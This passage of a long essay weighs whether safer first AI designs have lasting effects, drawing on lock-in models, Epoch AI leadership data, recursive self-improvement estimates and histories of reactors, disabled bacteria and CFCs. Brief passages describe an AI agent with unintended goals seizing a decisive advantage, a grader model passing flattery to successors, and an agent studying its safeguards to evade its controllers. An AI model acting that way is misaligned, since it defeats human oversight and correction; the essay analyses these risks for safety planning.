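Money for a beneficial use of AI, like money for oracles, could also speed up the development of general agents. In its appendices, Forethought argues that the effect depends on the application. An automated negotiation tool is far from the core of AI research, so it would mainly speed up general agents by attracting investment to AI, or delay them by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Forethought expects the net change to be very small. A tool that automates research in one field could have a larger effect because its methods may spread to AI research.

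Forecasting may be closer to the core than it looks, because an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to. A benchmark that rewarded better forecasts about the world might therefore help companies build better agents. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recognise this problem with benchmarks in general, and suggest choosing measures that improve performance on the target task while affecting other tasks as little as possible.

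In the invented example, suppose funding the forecasting tool also brought research agents forward by two months, from month 24 to month 22. Officials would then have the tool for four months before the agents arrived, but everyone would lose two months for other preparations, such as safety research. The trade would be worthwhile if each month with the tool was worth more than half as much as a month of delay. If the funding brought the agents forward by six months or more, they would arrive no later than the tool, and the funder would have gained nothing.

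A funder might also have no lasting effect on either date. If a charity builds a tool that a company would have built anyway, the company may work on something else. Forethought thinks the market might take a year or two to adjust, so a temporary gain could still matter if it came at a crucial time. It recommends choosing applications that companies have little reason to build, which are also the least likely to bring a lot of new investment into AI.

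### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

A real programme closely resembled the forecasting example. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, issued a *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It planned to spend about $8–10 million, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. It expected only a minority of projects to focus directly on global catastrophic risks. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Request for proposals*, asked mainly for models that could make judgements where large datasets don't provide the answer, and models that could explain the reasoning behind a forecast.

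The call closed on February 7, 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals but expected to fund fewer projects than planned. The original budget was at most a third of the $30 million with which Bengio launched LawZero, so the programme was already a small test of the strategy. Many of the projects could still be running in 2027, so it is too early to judge them by their results.

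Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a larger call, worth $10–30 million, on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), it would fund research, policy, implementation and field-building, particularly for people in poorer countries, but was not aimed at developing new AI tools. Such work could help a health ministry use AI well without making the models more capable.

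Between December 2025 and April 2026, Forethought researchers published designs for tools to help people reason, understand their strategic situation and coordinate, according to Forethought's *Owen Cotton-Barratt* page. *Design sketches for a more sensible world*, the overview, says the researchers hope to encourage people to build such tools, though they expect the eventual technologies to look quite different from the designs in some cases.

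In cybersecurity, developers could change the order of AI's uses by giving defenders access to models before attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three approaches: promoting access, managing it, or denying it by default. The defenders it aims to help include critical organisations with weak security. Early access could help them without anyone training a more capable model, so it need not make general agents arrive sooner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists AI tools that favour cyber defenders among its priorities, along with faster repair of weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Giving a water company early access to a frontier model requires the cooperation of the developer that controls it, whereas a charity can pay for a forecasting dataset on its own.

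## Whether the first systems matter more than later ones

Getting a safer AI system built first achieves little if everyone abandons it a year later. An early system could have lasting effects if its owner becomes too powerful to challenge, if it helps build its successors, or if people adopt its design as a standard and find it too hard to switch.

### A lead that nobody can overturn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first developer's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world, depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose Cedar, the imaginary company whose system designs its own successors, is four months ahead of its closest rival. If the transition takes ten years, the rival has time to copy, buy or steal what it lacks, but if it takes six weeks, Cedar finishes before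 the rival starts. Bostrom therefore expected one project to lead after a fast transition and several after a slow one.

The design of the first system matters most in the fast case. If Cedar has an oracle, the people who can ask it questions hold the advantage. They could ask for plans to seize power, but they would need other people to carry out those plans, and some of those people might refuse. If Cedar has an agent with goals nobody intended, the agent itself could hold the advantage, and then nobody would be able to correct its goals.

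Whoever holds such an advantage may not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom discussed this case but thought an AI might show less restraint, partly because it wouldn't need to keep a coalition of people together.

A decisive advantage could also protect people, since its holder could stop anyone from using a cheap weapon capable of destroying humanity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that this might be a reason to prefer a path where someone gains such an advantage. But the holder would have to be trustworthy, and competition for the advantage could lead developers to cut back on safety.

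### Systems that build their successors

An early system could also shape later ones without giving anyone that much power. AI systems now write code, grade other models' answers and help choose which experiments to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

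An AI system that helps train its successor can pass on its faults. If a model slightly prefers flattering answers and grades its successor's answers during training, the successor learns to flatter and may then grade the next model. A good system could similarly pass on its strengths. An honest predictor could search the successor's training code for rewards that encourage deception, or estimate the chance that a planned experiment would go wrong.

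How long the first systems influence later ones depends on how many design choices carry over from each generation to the next. If 90% carry over each time, about 35% of the original choices remain after ten generations, compared with about 3% if 70% carry over. Developers release new models every few months, so ten generations might take only a few years. They also replace methods that perform badly, so an inherited safety feature probably won't last unless it is useful or somebody insists on keeping it.

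### Arthur's model of lock-in

Customers can make an early design last even if the system plays no part in building its successors. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed this in a 1989 model of two competing technologies. Customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses one technology. Their tastes differ, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it.

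Suppose the technologies are oracles and agents. Half of the customers are cautious, like hospitals, and half are in a hurry, like trading firms. A cautious customer gets 12 units of value from an oracle and 3 from an agent, while a hurried one gets the reverse. Every earlier customer adds 2 units to the value of the system they chose, because they pay for improvements and train staff whom others can hire. If $n_O$ customers have chosen oracles and $n_A$ have chosen agents, a cautious customer chooses an agent when

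$$3 + 2n_A > 12 + 2n_O, \quad \text{or} \quad n_A - n_O > 4.5$$

At first, customers choose between agents and oracles according to their own tastes. But each technology becomes more valuable as more customers use it. Once agents are five customers ahead, even a hospital that would otherwise choose an oracle prefers an agent, so every new customer adds to the agents' lead and the market is locked in. Oracles lock in the same way if they get five ahead. If value didn't rise with use, customers would keep following their own tastes and both technologies would survive.

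In this example, each technology wins half the time, and the market locks in after 25 customers on average. The outcome depends on who happens to arrive early, so a small early intervention has a large effect. If a charity pays the first three customers to choose oracles, the chance that oracles win rises from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose 60% of customers prefer agents, as the argument from competition might lead us to expect. Oracles then win only 12% of the time without help, but 43% of the time if they start three customers ahead. The same help has much less effect later. If agents are already 50 customers ahead, the charity has to win over 46 customers in a row before even a hospital would choose an oracle without being paid.

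In the model, a technology that starts well can attract all the customers, even if a rival would have been more valuable had everyone chosen the rival instead. Arthur's examples included nuclear reactors.

### What carries over between AI designs

Unlike Arthur's customers, AI customers can change their minds. A company that rents a model over the internet can sometimes switch to another in an afternoon. Lock-in therefore depends on what the company would have to rebuild to switch, which varies a lot.

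Most computing infrastructure can be reused for a different design. For example, a data centre that runs agents can also run oracles. The software that companies build around agents is harder to reuse. A hospital that gives agents access to its appointment system and then closes its appointments office would have to hire people to do that work again if it later switched to an oracle.

The design people already use has an advantage in training data. Records of an agent finishing or failing tasks can help developers train a better agent. A list of questions people asked an oracle contains much less information about how to act. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI leads to more economic activity, which produces more data for the next system. Scientist AI could still learn from some of the agents' data by treating it as an account of what happened.

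Developers' skills also favor existing methods. Thousands of engineers know how to train agents on practice tasks, while hardly anyone has experience labelling a whole training set the way Bengio's design requires. Expectations also affect which ideas researchers look for. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that recent algorithms work best with a lot of computing power because developers expected to have more every year. Other algorithms might work well with less, but developers had little reason to look for them.

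Regulation may have the longest-lasting effect because laws are slow to change. A law that made a named doctor approve every prescription would favour tools while it was in force. Detailed standards for monitoring agents could favour agents instead, since a company that had paid to meet them would have less reason to switch to tools. So there is probably some lock-in around AI designs, but it comes more from working practices, data and laws than from the machines themselves.

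### How long first place has lasted

The historical record offers little evidence that being first leads to lasting dominance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the top spot between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

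These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead, because they measure each model's lead separately. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until the company's o1 overtook it, but OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind either. Epoch AI compared them with the best closed models on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months. Epoch treated an open model as having caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the lag was six months.

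The average gap in capability was eight ECI points. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so eight points is a little over six months of progress. That is closer to the stricter measure. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. A company like Alder, which keeps its system in-house, might not appear in the data.

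The lead has moved between companies much more than between countries. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

Lock-in around a design is still possible. Companies have often overtaken one another, but they did so using large language models, and many adopted similar ways of training those models to reason and act. A company that invents a successful design can lose first place because others copy the design. That could improve safety if the first successful design is a safe one. It may also be harder to overtake the leader with a different design than with the same one.

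### What a cautious leader can do with a few months

A short lead still gives its holder some time for safety. Suppose a leader moves a share $f$ of its research effort from making its systems more capable to making them safer, and its progress slows in proportion. Its rival keeps going at full speed and gains $f$ months on it every month. A lead of $L$ months therefore lasts

$$\frac{L}{f}$$

months. Here is how long three of Epoch's figures would last:

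| Lead | All effort on safety | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks, the median time at the top | 7 weeks | 14 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Four months, the lag of open-weight models | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Seven months, the average lag of Chinese models | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

The total amount of safety work is the same in every column. A four-month lead lets the leader spend the equivalent of four months of the whole laboratory's effort on safety, whether it does the work all at once or spreads it over 16 months. If making an agent safe takes the laboratory a year of full effort, the leader can do only a third of the work before the rival catches up.

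Spreading safety work out over time helps with tests that take a long time no matter how many people work on them. A leading developer could watch an agent in one hospital for a year while spending a quarter of its effort on safety, but it couldn't finish that test during a four-month pause. However, its systems would keep getting more powerful during the test, so stopping is better if the current system may already be dangerous.

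No single company can use all the lead time in the lower rows of the table. Closed developers would have to slow down together to use up their lead over open-weight models, as would American developers to use up theirs over China. A company that slowed down alone would soon fall behind its closest competitor, unless that competitor was also worried enough to hold back, as the second team sometimes is in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the benefits of safety work can outlast the lead. If the leader finds a cheap way to make agents more honest and publishes it, its rivals may use the method after they overtake it.

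### Whether AI-led research would lengthen leads

The figures on past leads could become a poor guide to future ones if AI takes over AI research. The leading developer would then have the best AI for doing research as well as the best product, and could use that AI to extend its lead. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback must be to cause what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

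Their calculation follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $r$ is the return to research, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how strongly capabilities respond to more efficient algorithms. They estimate that $r$ is about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5 on a scale based on the ECI. The condition then requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to be more than about 0.15, so one extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

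For comparison, they take a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude gained 16 ECI points between February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

On these numbers, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, which raises research effort by nearly 50%. But effort would have to double to maintain the same rate of progress, because new ideas get harder to find, so the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

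The true figure could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only about 2% to 4% per point. Research also depends on experiments that need a lot of computing power, not just on people's work.

But an average can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. There are signs that the benefit has grown. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors describe the calculation as very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

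Even if the condition were met, the acceleration might soon end. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress jumps and then stalls because, as in Amdahl's law, the parts AI can't yet improve limit the overall speed. They also think AI may get much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as optimising code, before it improves as much at messier work. A company with that kind of lead might have extraordinary algorithms but no decisive advantage over governments and armies.

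Faster progress would widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival even if the lead stayed the same length in months. At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month lead is worth five points. If AI-led research made everyone's progress five times as fast, and the rival still reached each stage four months after the leader, the gap would grow to 25 points, roughly the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is why Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power.

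To extend its lead, the leader would need something its rivals couldn't get. For example, it might keep its best model for its own research while rivals used weaker ones. Sales could also help it buy more chips than its rivals. At present, though, AI companies get most of their money from investors betting on future success, so a promising follower can buy chips too. Turning better algorithms into better systems also takes computing power, which limits how far a leader can get through research alone.

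A cautious leader in this faster world would have the same four months but would have to deal with changes that used to take 20 months. AI could speed up some of the safety work, but it couldn't make a year-long hospital trial finish in four months.

### The argument that safety makes the eventual failure worse

The argument so far for a safer first system has been that it reduces harm, at least for a while. "AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?", by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, argues that it might increase harm instead. The paper imagines a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. The higher fall might kill her rather than break a few bones, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

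Their argument about AI has four premises:

- There will be a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
- If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

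The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. The philosophers present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to reject. They don't object to safety measures in general, since sterilising a scalpel, for instance, doesn't lead to more dangerous scalpels. But an oracle that worked well for five years could lead governments to trust much more powerful systems, and its good record could attract investment that brought those systems sooner.

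Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, such as the programmer who writes a safety check or the switch that cuts the power. Each step toward perfect safety is also harder than the last because it requires more precision, while doing damage requires none. And if safety and danger grew at the same rate, danger would sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happened, the worse the results would be.

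The argument can hold even if a later failure isn't certain. Suppose a failure now would kill 20,000 people, while a failure in ten years would kill a million. A safety measure that prevents the early failure reduces expected deaths only if it has more than a 98% chance of preventing the later one too. Anyone who rejects the argument out of optimism therefore has to believe either that safety will be extremely good or that the damage will grow much more slowly than in this example.

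Another reply is to reduce the damage when a failure happens, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues respond that nets depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than preventing it. However, they accept that some measures could help prevent failures and also limit the damage. Handles fixed to the cliff would make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab. Limits on what an agent can access may work similarly, since they can prevent some accidents and make others smaller.

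The most convincing reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. In one of the paper's own examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but saving the village is still obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case, but reply that we can't be certain of a later AI disaster, and that a small disaster might lead people to take precautions against a larger one.

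That reply shows an important difference between AI and the climber, who starts again from the ground after a fall. AI developers still have their models, chips and staff after an accident, and can carry on from about where they stopped. Leaving out a safety measure therefore adds an early disaster to the later one unless the early disaster changes what people do. In the numerical example, if the later disaster would otherwise be certain, the early one would have to reduce its probability by more than two percentage points to save lives overall. That could happen, since governments often act only after people have died. But the new precautions would be what saved lives, and governments could adopt them without waiting for a disaster.

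The argument is strongest against measures that make powerful systems easier to sell without making a serious failure less likely or less harmful. A filter that stops embarrassing answers might be one such measure. The argument is much weaker against a developer that uses its lead to stop and test, because that developer isn't building anything more powerful while it tests.

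## Safety and the choice of first designs in other technologies

Nuclear engineers, geneticists and chemists have had to choose between designs with different dangers. Enough time has passed to see who made each choice, what part safety played in it, and whether the choice lasted.

### Reactors built for submarines

Nuclear reactors need a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most also need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. In the 1950s engineers could choose between several combinations. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both purposes. Britain and France built reactors with graphite moderators and carbon dioxide coolant, and Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate. Today more than four-fifths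 of the world's power reactors use light water.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and spent heavily on developing it. The Navy wanted a compact engine for submarines, and Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* adds that the water also shielded the crew from radiation. The Navy tried liquid sodium as a coolant in one submarine, but sodium reacts violently with water and the system leaked, so the Navy replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. Safety therefore had some influence on the design, but the concern was for submarine crews rather than for people living near a reactor in a city.

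The first full-scale American civilian plant, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used the naval type. The US government then helped European utilities buy light-water plants, and in the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen at fixed prices and lost a lot of money on them. Builders learned from each plant how to make the next one cheaper, much as early customers add value to a technology in Arthur's model. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969.

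An invented example shows what this does to the safety cost. Suppose each doubling of the number of plants built cuts the cost of the next one by 10%. If builders have finished 32 light-water plants and two gas-cooled ones, light water is four doublings ahead, and its cost has fallen to

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

of what it would be with only two plants. A gas-cooled plant then costs about 52% more, even if the two designs would cost the same with equal experience. A utility that preferred the gas-cooled design for safety would have had to pay almost nothing extra at the start, but a great deal ten years later.

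It is less clear that light water was the more dangerous choice. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) claims light water blocked alternatives that were "both safer and more economical". The safety claim mostly concerns what happens when cooling fails. A reactor still produces about 7% of its full heat just after it shuts down, and more than 1% an hour later, which is over 30 megawatts in a large plant. A light-water core packs its fuel tightly and can start to melt within hours. A gas-cooled core is much bigger for the same power, and its graphite absorbs a lot of heat, so operators have longer to respond.

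Graphite reactors have dangers of their own, so whether they are safer than light-water reactors depends on which failure we worry about. A British graphite reactor that made plutonium for weapons caught fire in 1957. At Chernobyl, where the reactor combined graphite with water cooling, the graphite kept the chain reaction going as the water boiled away, and the power surged. In a light-water reactor, losing the water also removes the moderator, so the chain reaction stops.

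The economic part of the claim also has a counterexample. Britain stayed with gas cooling in the 1960s and chose its own Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor over American light water reactors. *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* reports that people have called this one of the worse decisions a British government ever made. One of the plants, Dungeness B, took from 1965 to 1983 to produce any electricity. This might mean the design was bad, or only that Britain had to pay for all the learning itself. We can't tell which from the history, because no country gave gas cooling as much money or as many orders as light water had.

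*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer type of reactor, even after severe accidents. That is mostly right, but this lock-in still left plenty of room to make light-water reactors safer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators demanded better instruments and training, and some newer light-water reactors can cool themselves for three days without outside power.

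### Bacteria that couldn't live outside the laboratory

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. The scientist Robert Pollack telephoned to object, and Berg eventually put the experiment on hold. In 1973, a much easier method let scientists combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some of these recombinant DNA experiments. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone observed it.

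*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to agree on how to resume recombinant DNA research. They could rely on physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and careful habits. But many newcomers to the field had little training in handling germs, and Fredrickson describes laboratories where researchers still sucked up virus cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged tubes. The conference therefore also called for biological containment, meaning bacteria that would die if they escaped. The same distinction exists in AI between boxing a system and designing the system inside the box to be safe.

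Ordinary *E. coli* was popular because it grows fast, is easy to keep and tolerates a wide range of conditions (Peterson 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). The disabled version had to lose much of that tolerance. According to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*, the geneticist Roy Curtiss proposed the disabled strain at the conference and volunteered to make it himself.

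His strain, χ1776, had several separate weaknesses:

- It couldn't make diaminopimelic acid, which *E. coli* needs for its cell wall. Without a supply from outside, a growing cell bursts.
- It couldn't make thymine, which it needed to copy its DNA.
- Bile salts killed it, so it would be unlikely to survive in a human gut.
- Ultraviolet light killed it easily, so sunlight would be dangerous to it.

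Curtiss applied for a patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, on September 27, 1976, so the work took at most 19 months from the conference. The patent recommends deleting genes or disabling each function with two separate mutations, so that the bacteria can't easily mutate back. A litre of dense culture holds about $10^{12}$ cells. If a single mutation reverses in one cell in $10^8$, about 10,000 cells in that litre will have recovered the function. If two independent mutations must both reverse, the rate is one in $10^{16}$, and we would expect one such cell in 10,000 litres.

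All this made χ1776 unpleasant to work with. DSMZ's *DSM 3804*, a catalogue entry from a German collection of microorganisms, lists five nutrients that users must supply, the two above and three others. It gives a growing temperature of 30°C because the strain is sensitive to 37°C. It also includes a warning that traces of detergent can harm the strain, so a badly rinsed flask could ruin an experiment.

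Scientists used χ1776 anyway, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made the safety guidelines a condition of its grants. A safer host could also make more research permissible, since the conference had ruled out some experiments with the bacteria and containment then available. Companies didn't depend on NIH money, but Grace reports that they followed the guidelines too, and more rigorously than most universities. Hoffmann, Diggans and colleagues note in *Safety by design* (2023) that even industry used χ1776 before everyone moved to strains that were easier to handle.

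The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. By then, scientists had done many experiments without any harm they could trace to recombinant DNA, and they later learned that microbes routinely exchange DNA in nature. The guidelines were also easy to relax because their designers had always meant to review them as evidence came in. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, as harmless and called for looser rules on it. Few people had a reason to accept the inconvenience of a disabled host once the rules no longer required one.

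Of the three cases, χ1776 is the clearest example of people building a design specifically to be safer and then getting a whole field to use it. But it wasn't the first recombinant host, because scientists had put foreign DNA into ordinary *E. coli* before the pause. It also stayed in use only as long as the funder required it. The general improvement in laboratory habits lasted longer, probably because those habits were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

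We also don't know whether the disabled bacteria would have prevented a disaster. The geneticist George Church told Grace that he and his colleagues had tested strains disabled by removing a gene for making some nutrient. When wild *E. coli* broke open nearby, their contents fed the disabled bacteria, which survived. Wild *E. coli* live in the gut and in sewers, where an escaped strain would end up. Doubling the mutations makes it much harder for a strain to mutate back, but it gives no protection when the surroundings supply the missing nutrient. Similarly, a calculation that assumes a predictor's mistakes are independent fails when they come from a shared flaw.

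Grace also points out that the value of partial protection depends greatly on the danger. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month, and precautions halve the chance. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions halve the number of stomach aches, but if it destroys civilisation, they only delay the destruction by about a month.

Researchers are still improving biological containment. *Genetic Entanglement Enables Ultrastable Biocontainment in the Mammalian Gut* describes a system for containing engineered bacteria. In the laboratory, fewer than one cell in ten billion escaped, while the NIH guidelines allow one in a hundred million. After the bacteria had passed through mice, the estimated escape rate was one in ten million, ten times the NIH limit. An AI developer who tests a safeguard only in the laboratory could be similarly misled.

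### Replacing a refrigerant that seemed safe

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular because they were safer than the refrigerants they replaced. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, and a leak could poison a family. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, a chemist working for General Motors, and his colleagues identified CFCs as an alternative that was neither poisonous nor flammable. Midgley later demonstrated both properties to an audience of chemists by inhaling some and using it to blow out a candle. Manufacturers adopted CFCs for refrigerators, and then for spray cans, foam and cleaning electronics.

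Safety helped decide the design here without a regulator, because customers could easily understand the danger of a poisonous leak and gave up nothing to avoid it. But nobody was thinking about the upper atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs would drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

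The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when further rules looked unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. DuPont resumed its research the following year, as international limits became more likely. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Later agreements ended nearly all production in richer countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. A fund helped developing countries pay for the change.

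It therefore took about 22 years from the first warning to end production in the richer countries. The damage takes even longer to undo. One common CFC lasts about 100 years in the atmosphere, so after 50 years

$$e^{-50/100} \approx 0.61$$

or 61% of it is still there. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover fully only in the 2060s. The world could afford to wait because each extra year of CFCs did a limited amount of harm.

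The treaty also remained effective despite some cheating. In the 2010s some factories, many of them in eastern China, secretly made a banned CFC. Monitoring stations detected the gas, and emissions fell again after governments and journalists investigated. The few years of illegal production delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, so this was the kind of ban that Bostrom thought could work despite some violations.

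People often say that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes for CFCs existed. DuPont's behaviour suggests that the prospect of limits also encouraged the development of substitutes, since the company spent money on them when it expected limits. Expected limits may also encourage work on safer AI designs, because developers who expect to remain free to sell any agent they like have little reason to pay for a full-scale test of a non-agentic predictor. Some CFC substitutes still damaged ozone, though less than CFCs, and others were powerful greenhouse gases, which countries agreed in 2016 to reduce.

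### Which conditions AI shares

The three cases differ in the conditions that made a safer design easy or hard to adopt, and AI in 2026 matches none of them completely:

| Condition | Reactors | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | A few governments and manufacturers | A small scientific field | A few large chemical companies | A handful of leaders, with open-weight developers some months behind |
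| Funder's leverage | Strong, but the Navy used it to get submarines | Strong, and the NIH used it for safety | Weak, so governments used a treaty | Divided among investors and customers, who mostly want capable agents |
| Safety cost | Rose as light water gained experience | Fussy bacteria and slower work | Moderate, and producers could sell the substitutes | Low for some safeguards, unknown for a non-agentic predictor |
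| Visibility of harm | Rare but dramatic accidents | None appeared | Hidden for decades, then easy to measure | Some visible incidents, but hidden goals are hard to detect |
| Reversibility | Low for the basic design, higher for its details | High for the rules, low for an escaped organism | High for production, slow for the atmosphere | High for a model a company hosts, low for one that anyone has downloaded |

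AI shares some of the advantages that geneticists had in 1975. Only a few organisations can build the most capable systems, and some of the field's best-known scientists are warning about the dangers. When Grace compared the two fields in 2015, AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk, but Bengio now does. Companies also have reason to worry about lawsuits and legislation. On the last night of the Asilomar conference, a law professor spoke about who would have to pay if an experiment hurt somebody. His talk frightened the scientists, and they produced recommendations the next day.

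The biggest difference is that nobody has the leverage over AI companies that the NIH had over geneticists. A scientist who ignored the NIH could lose the money for the whole laboratory, whereas an AI company that annoys one investor can look for another. A government could create similar leverage by controlling access to chips, as Aguirre proposes, but that would require a law, which the geneticists never needed. Even in 1975 the scientists' agreement didn't settle the matter. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court.

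The good behaviour of biotechnology companies is some evidence that commercial developers will follow voluntary rules. Grace says they had strong incentives to comply and more money for safety than universities did. However, the astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make an agreement like Asilomar's harder today. For example, many companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous sequences, but no government required this when Hoffmann and colleagues wrote in 2023. The price of DNA was falling while the cost of checking wasn't, so companies that checked were at a growing competitive disadvantage.

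The reactor case is probably the closest match for how AI companies choose designs. Submarines needed compact reactors, and the resulting design spread to power stations, which didn't need compact reactors. Similarly, customers who want software written quickly could pay for agents that other people later use to run hospitals. But switching to a safer AI design should be easier than switching reactor designs, because reactors take years to build and run for decades, unless customers have reorganised their work around agents.

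The comparison between oracles and disabled bacteria fails in an important respect, because an oracle can't do the part of an agent's job that involves acting. χ1776 was awkward, but it could still do what its users needed, which was to copy DNA inside a laboratory. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* describes the same problem in biology. The thinking that came out of Asilomar equated containment with safety, which no longer necessarily works for organisms that people intend to release, such as crops or bacteria that clean up pollution.

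A capable AI agent might study the safeguards placed on it and look for ways around the people controlling it. CFCs and reactors can't do this, and an escaped bacterium can evolve but can't understand safeguards. Measures that worked against these hazards could therefore fail against such an agent.

### Why famous cases mislead

We can't infer from three cases how often safety decides which design comes first, especially when writers chose the cases because they were interesting. Grace notes that the actions at Asilomar may look effective partly because people picked them out afterwards as important. The reactor case, by contrast, is famous because economists wanted an example of a market that might have settled on the wrong technology.

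The effect of this selection could be large. Suppose people make 100 attempts to get a safer design built first, and ten succeed. If 80% of the successes become famous but only 10% of the failures do, we will hear about eight successes and nine failures. Such attempts will then seem to succeed 47% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The famous cases also leave out attempts that nobody recorded and safe designs that won because they were cheaper.

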